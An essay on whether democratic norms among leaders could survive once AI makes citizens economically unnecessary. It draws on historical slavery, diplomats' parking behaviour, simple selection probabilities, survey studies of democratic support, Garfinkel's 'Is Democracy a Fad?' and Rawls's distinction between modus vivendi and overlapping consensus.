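A prime minister who could use obedient machines to stay in office might still leave after losing an election, because they believe staying would be wrong. For democracy to survive, every later prime minister who loses has to make the same choice. The norm account therefore holds only if leaders' scruples last for generations when nobody can punish the leaders who lack them.

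### Beliefs that follow profits

In the 2025 exchange about Norway in the comments on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, one commenter argued that such scruples would wear away. Ideology can resist material incentives for a time, the commenter wrote, but "it can't take sustained pressure". A government might begin paying everyone a basic income out of conviction, but after a few years or decades, the people who controlled the AI would ask why they were supporting a population they didn't need and would find a justification for stopping.

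The commenter's example was slavery. European Christians had mostly opposed enslaving other Christians since Roman times and had taken little interest in Africa. Once colonies in the Americas made forced labour very profitable, these Christians decided they had a duty to convert and civilise the people they enslaved. The commenter thought this was too convenient to be a coincidence.

A norm can give way when people would lose something by following it, as happened in colonial Virginia. Many English settlers believed that nobody could lawfully hold a Christian as a slave, so a slave who accepted baptism might have a claim to freedom. In 1667, when this norm would have deprived settlers of their workers, the colony's assembly declared that baptism did not free a slave.

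The end of British slavery is harder to explain by incentives. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, when the trade was still profitable, and in 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in most of the empire. It paid their owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. Revolts had made slavery look more costly, but moral campaigning was clearly a major cause. Most of the campaigners owned no slaves, though, and they won by getting Parliament to overrule the people who did. They could act on their convictions against a material interest because they had some power over the people who profited. If AI left all the power with its owners, only the owners' own convictions could restrain them.

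Scruples could disappear from a country's leadership in three ways. Individual leaders might change their minds, ambitious people might be more likely to reach the top, or new leaders might grow up in conditions where they never learn the norm. We can't tell from the slavery example which of these to expect.

### Leaders who change their minds

One participant in the exchange thought that power over a group they don't belong to easily corrupts most people. Another thought that power distorts rulers' information rather than changing their values, because subordinates flatter them and hide bad news. If so, a ruler with honest AI advisers might stay decent, but only if the ruler wants to hear the truth, since a ruler who controls the advisers can also train them to flatter.

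Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied what officials do when nobody can punish them. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity protected United Nations diplomats in Manhattan from parking enforcement, so only their own norms restrained them. Diplomats from countries with high corruption accumulated significantly more unpaid violations, while Norway's diplomats had none. When the city gained the power to confiscate their number plates, unpaid violations dropped sharply.

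*Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the differences between countries persisted over time. This is evidence that norms can survive without local enforcement. But diplomats had very little to gain from parking illegally, and after a few years they went home to superiors who could still end their careers. The paper also reports more violations by diplomats from countries where people viewed the United States less favourably. Diplomats' restraint seems to have depended partly on how they felt about the people they were inconveniencing, which is a bad sign for a country whose parties despise each other.

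### A filter for ambition

Democracy could fail even if no leader ever changed their mind. Suppose each new leader has a 5% chance of being willing to seize power, and nothing would stop the attempt. If leaders stay in office for four years on average, a country would have 20 of them in 80 years, and the chance that none is willing is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

The 5% figure might be too low for leaders even if it is right for politicians in general. People who badly want power work harder to get it and have fewer qualms about how they do it. If politicians who would seize power are three times as likely as others to reach the top, their share among leaders is about 14% rather than 5%.

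| Chance that a new leader is willing | None of 10 | None of 20 | None of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 14% | 22% | 5% | Under 0.1% |

A successful seizure of power may need to happen only once, so every leader has to refuse. The calculation is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats leaders as independent draws even though leaders of the same country share an upbringing and a political culture. Suppose a country is equally likely to be one where no leader would be willing to seize power, because its people find a coup as unthinkable as torturing someone for fun, or one where each leader has a 10% chance of being willing. The average is still 5%, but the chance that none of 20 leaders is willing rises from 36% to 56%. Norway might be a country of the first kind. None of its elected prime ministers has attempted a coup, but we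 can't tell from this whether Norwegians find coups unthinkable, because until now other people could have stopped one.

A modest constraint protects democracy far more than a modest improvement in leaders' character. If 5% of leaders would still make an attempt, but only one attempt in 50 succeeded, democracy would have a 98% chance of surviving the same 20 leaders. The true figure would be higher, because those odds would deter some of the 5%.

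### Successors and the short history of democracy

Today's politicians learned their norms in countries that needed their citizens, but their successors may grow up in countries that don't. The commenter who brought up slavery described a fairly peaceful decline in which everyone gets an allowance, but it buys less each year as the owners of AI find uses for the money that they consider worthier. People lose hope and have fewer children, and protests give the owners an excuse for repression. At each step the owners are only using their own property or defending themselves, and a leader born halfway through the decline would find it normal.

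In the selection example, suppose the first leader has a 1% chance of being willing to seize power, and the chance rises by one percentage point with each successor, reaching 20% for the twentieth. The chance that none of the 20 is willing is then about 10%, compared with 82% if each leader's chance had stayed at 1%.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, looks at a much longer period in the essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Two centuries is not long for a social trend. Democracy in ancient Greece lasted about that long before it died out, and European witch-hunting spread rapidly in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. But Christianity and Islam have remained influential for well over a thousand years.

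Garfinkel then asks why democracy spread when it did, drawing on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Rich people in farming societies owned land, which voters could easily divide up. Factories are harder to divide and easier to move, and their owners benefit from educated workers, so industrial elites had less to fear from letting people vote. Denying people the vote also became riskier, because workers lived close together in cities, armies needed mass recruitment, and unrest in one place could disrupt production everywhere.

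Full automation would undo much of this by removing workers' leverage. Elites would also have more to fear from elections, since a large class living on welfare payments could vote to take wealth that its owners had visibly not worked for. Garfinkel thinks we may be living in a short period, between industrialisation and automation, that happens to suit democracy. Garfinkel estimates a roughly 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than today.

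A rough rule of thumb gives a similar answer. If we observe a 200-year-old trend at a random point in its life, the chance that it lasts another 1,000 years is 200/1,200, or about 17%. But this only shows how little we learn from a short record when we ignore everything else we know. Garfinkel gives examples of trends that reversed and trends that lasted, but doesn't count how often trends of this age reverse. A fair count would be difficult, because historians may have missed many short-lived trends.

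The economic theory mostly explains why elites let democracy emerge, and Garfinkel acknowledges that it leaves out cultural factors. People may have first accepted democracy because of factories and mass armies but now value it for its own sake. Five thousand years of dictatorship provide little evidence about whether they would give it up, because hardly any of those societies had been democratic long enough to test this.

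### Learning to value democracy

Democratic values could outlive the conditions that produced them if each generation found its own reasons to adopt them. Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2023), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, tested whether people come to support democracy by living in one. In surveys covering around 560,000 people in 110 countries, respondents rated democracy, army rule, government by experts, and a strong leader who needn't bother with parliament and elections. They combined these ratings into an index and counted the years each respondent had lived under democracy since age six.

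Because countries became democratic at different times, people of the same age have had very different amounts of experience with democracy. The researchers compared each age group with other age groups in its own country, with people of the same age elsewhere, and with itself in earlier or later surveys. Lasting differences between countries therefore can't explain the results.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that another 20 years of democracy raised support for it by about 8% of a standard deviation, slightly more than half the gap in support between the United States and Argentina. Almost the whole effect came from years when democracy was working well, whether they judged that by economic growth, low corruption, internal peace or public spending. Years of unsuccessful democracy generally made little difference. Successful autocracies didn't increase support for autocracy.

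This is encouraging for a democracy that lives on income from AI. If its governments keep the peace and pay for good services, each generation should learn to support democracy, even if the factories and armies that first made it possible are gone. A dictator who shared the money just as generously might not win people over to dictatorship.

The study also suggests that support for democracy wouldn't last long on memory alone. Democracy in the ten years before a person's birth had no effect on their views, so parents seem to pass on little of their own support. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that support comes from experience and not from a deep cultural trait. Children born after a seizure of power would therefore probably not share their parents' attachment to democracy. Similarly, in Besley and Persson's model, fewer people hold democratic values after a spell of autocracy.

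These are also the public's values, but leaders decide whether to leave office. Acemoglu and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that public support for democracy still matters. In countries with a long democratic record, sharp economic downturns were less likely to lead to coups where support was higher. An increase in support equal to the difference between mainland China and Hong Kong reduced the effect of a downturn on coups by 25%. The surveys were often more recent than the coups, so some of the causation could run the other way. Public support may also work mainly by making plotters expect resistance, in which case it would no longer protect democracy once resistance was hopeless.

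### A few generous owners

A participant in the exchange raised a more hopeful argument, which doesn't require most powerful people to be good:

1. AI will create unimaginable wealth.
2. Some people are at least slightly altruistic.
3. Some of these people will probably end up with a considerable share of the wealth and power.
4. They would rather give up a tiny part of it than watch the greatest humanitarian catastrophe in history.

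Paying everyone an income becomes affordable if the economy grows enough. Giving eight billion people 20,000 dollars a year each would cost 160 trillion dollars, more than the world earns today. In an economy a thousand times larger, the same payments would take about 0.13% of all income. One person with 1% of that income could pay for everybody with about 13% of their own income, and a group of such people could share the cost.

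Others in the exchange doubted that altruists would be able to help, since most people might live under the control of somebody who could refuse to let an altruist feed them. The filter for ambition may also keep people too scrupulous to do what winning requires from ever acquiring that much power. One participant thought altruists would have to act early and drastically, in effect using AI to overthrow the government before less generous people took control. Altruism would then be a motive for seizing power, and would add to *B*, the gain from success in the notation from the Norwegian case.

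Even if the argument is right, it covers only people's material welfare, not their political power. The benefactor in the example can spend 13% of their income on everyone else and still decide what happens to the other 87%. Letting everyone vote on how to use the AI would put the whole income at risk, including the funding for whatever project the benefactor cares about most. Getting richer makes generosity easier to afford, but it doesn't reduce this risk. One person who replied in the exchange accepted every step of the argument and still expected Earth to become something like a nature reserve for humans, with the rest of the universe going to the powerful.

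People in such a reserve might live very well, but without political power they could not make the benefactor's heirs keep paying. They would depend on the heirs feeling the same way as the benefactor, and the selection calculation applies to benefactors as well as to prime ministers.

### Treaties and shared principles

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished two kinds of agreement on democracy in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In a modus vivendi, citizens obey the rules because it serves their interests. Rawls compared this to a treaty between two states with conflicting aims, each ready to pursue its own at the other's expense if conditions change. Such an agreement lasts only as long as the balance of power does. In an overlapping consensus, citizens who disagree about religion and much else support democracy because they accept the same principles of justice, and they would go on supporting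 it after becoming strong enough to do without it.

Rawls hoped that a modus vivendi could grow into an overlapping consensus. In his account, people first accept democracy because it is better than civil war. If its institutions then work well for long enough, people get used to compromise, begin to trust one another, and eventually accept democracy's principles. The survey evidence fits this hope reasonably well, because there too support comes from democracy's success.

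Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, uses the models of Przeworski, Weingast and others to defend self-interest against Rawls. Unlike a treaty between states, democracy has rules for transferring power, so a change of government needn't weaken anyone's reasons to obey. Self-interested citizens also have reason to compromise and, as in Weingast's model, to defend their opponents' rights. Basu calls this equitable self-interest, a term from the political theorist Danielle Allen, and contrasts it with rivalrous self-interest, which ignores the effect on others.

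This answers Rawls well where rival parties regularly replace each other in government, as they have in Norway, but less well where one group no longer needs the others. Basu accepts that unforeseen events can change the payoffs until citizens no longer have reason to cooperate. AI might be such an event. Equitable self-interest seems particularly vulnerable, since it means treating people well because their cooperation is worth having.

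Shared principles would survive that change better, but as Rawls recognised, it is reasonable to expect people to act on fair terms only if they can rely on others to do the same. *When Public Reason Fails Us* explains that everyone in a society might want to act justly and still act unjustly, because they are unsure what the others will do.

Powerful AI could make it much harder for political rivals to be sure of each other's intentions. Two party leaders might both sincerely want to obey election results, but each control AI systems that could seize power overnight. If neither could see what the other's systems were for, each might strike first in the mistaken belief that democracy had to be saved from the other. They would be more likely to act on their principles if independent inspectors could examine both sets of systems and publish what they found.
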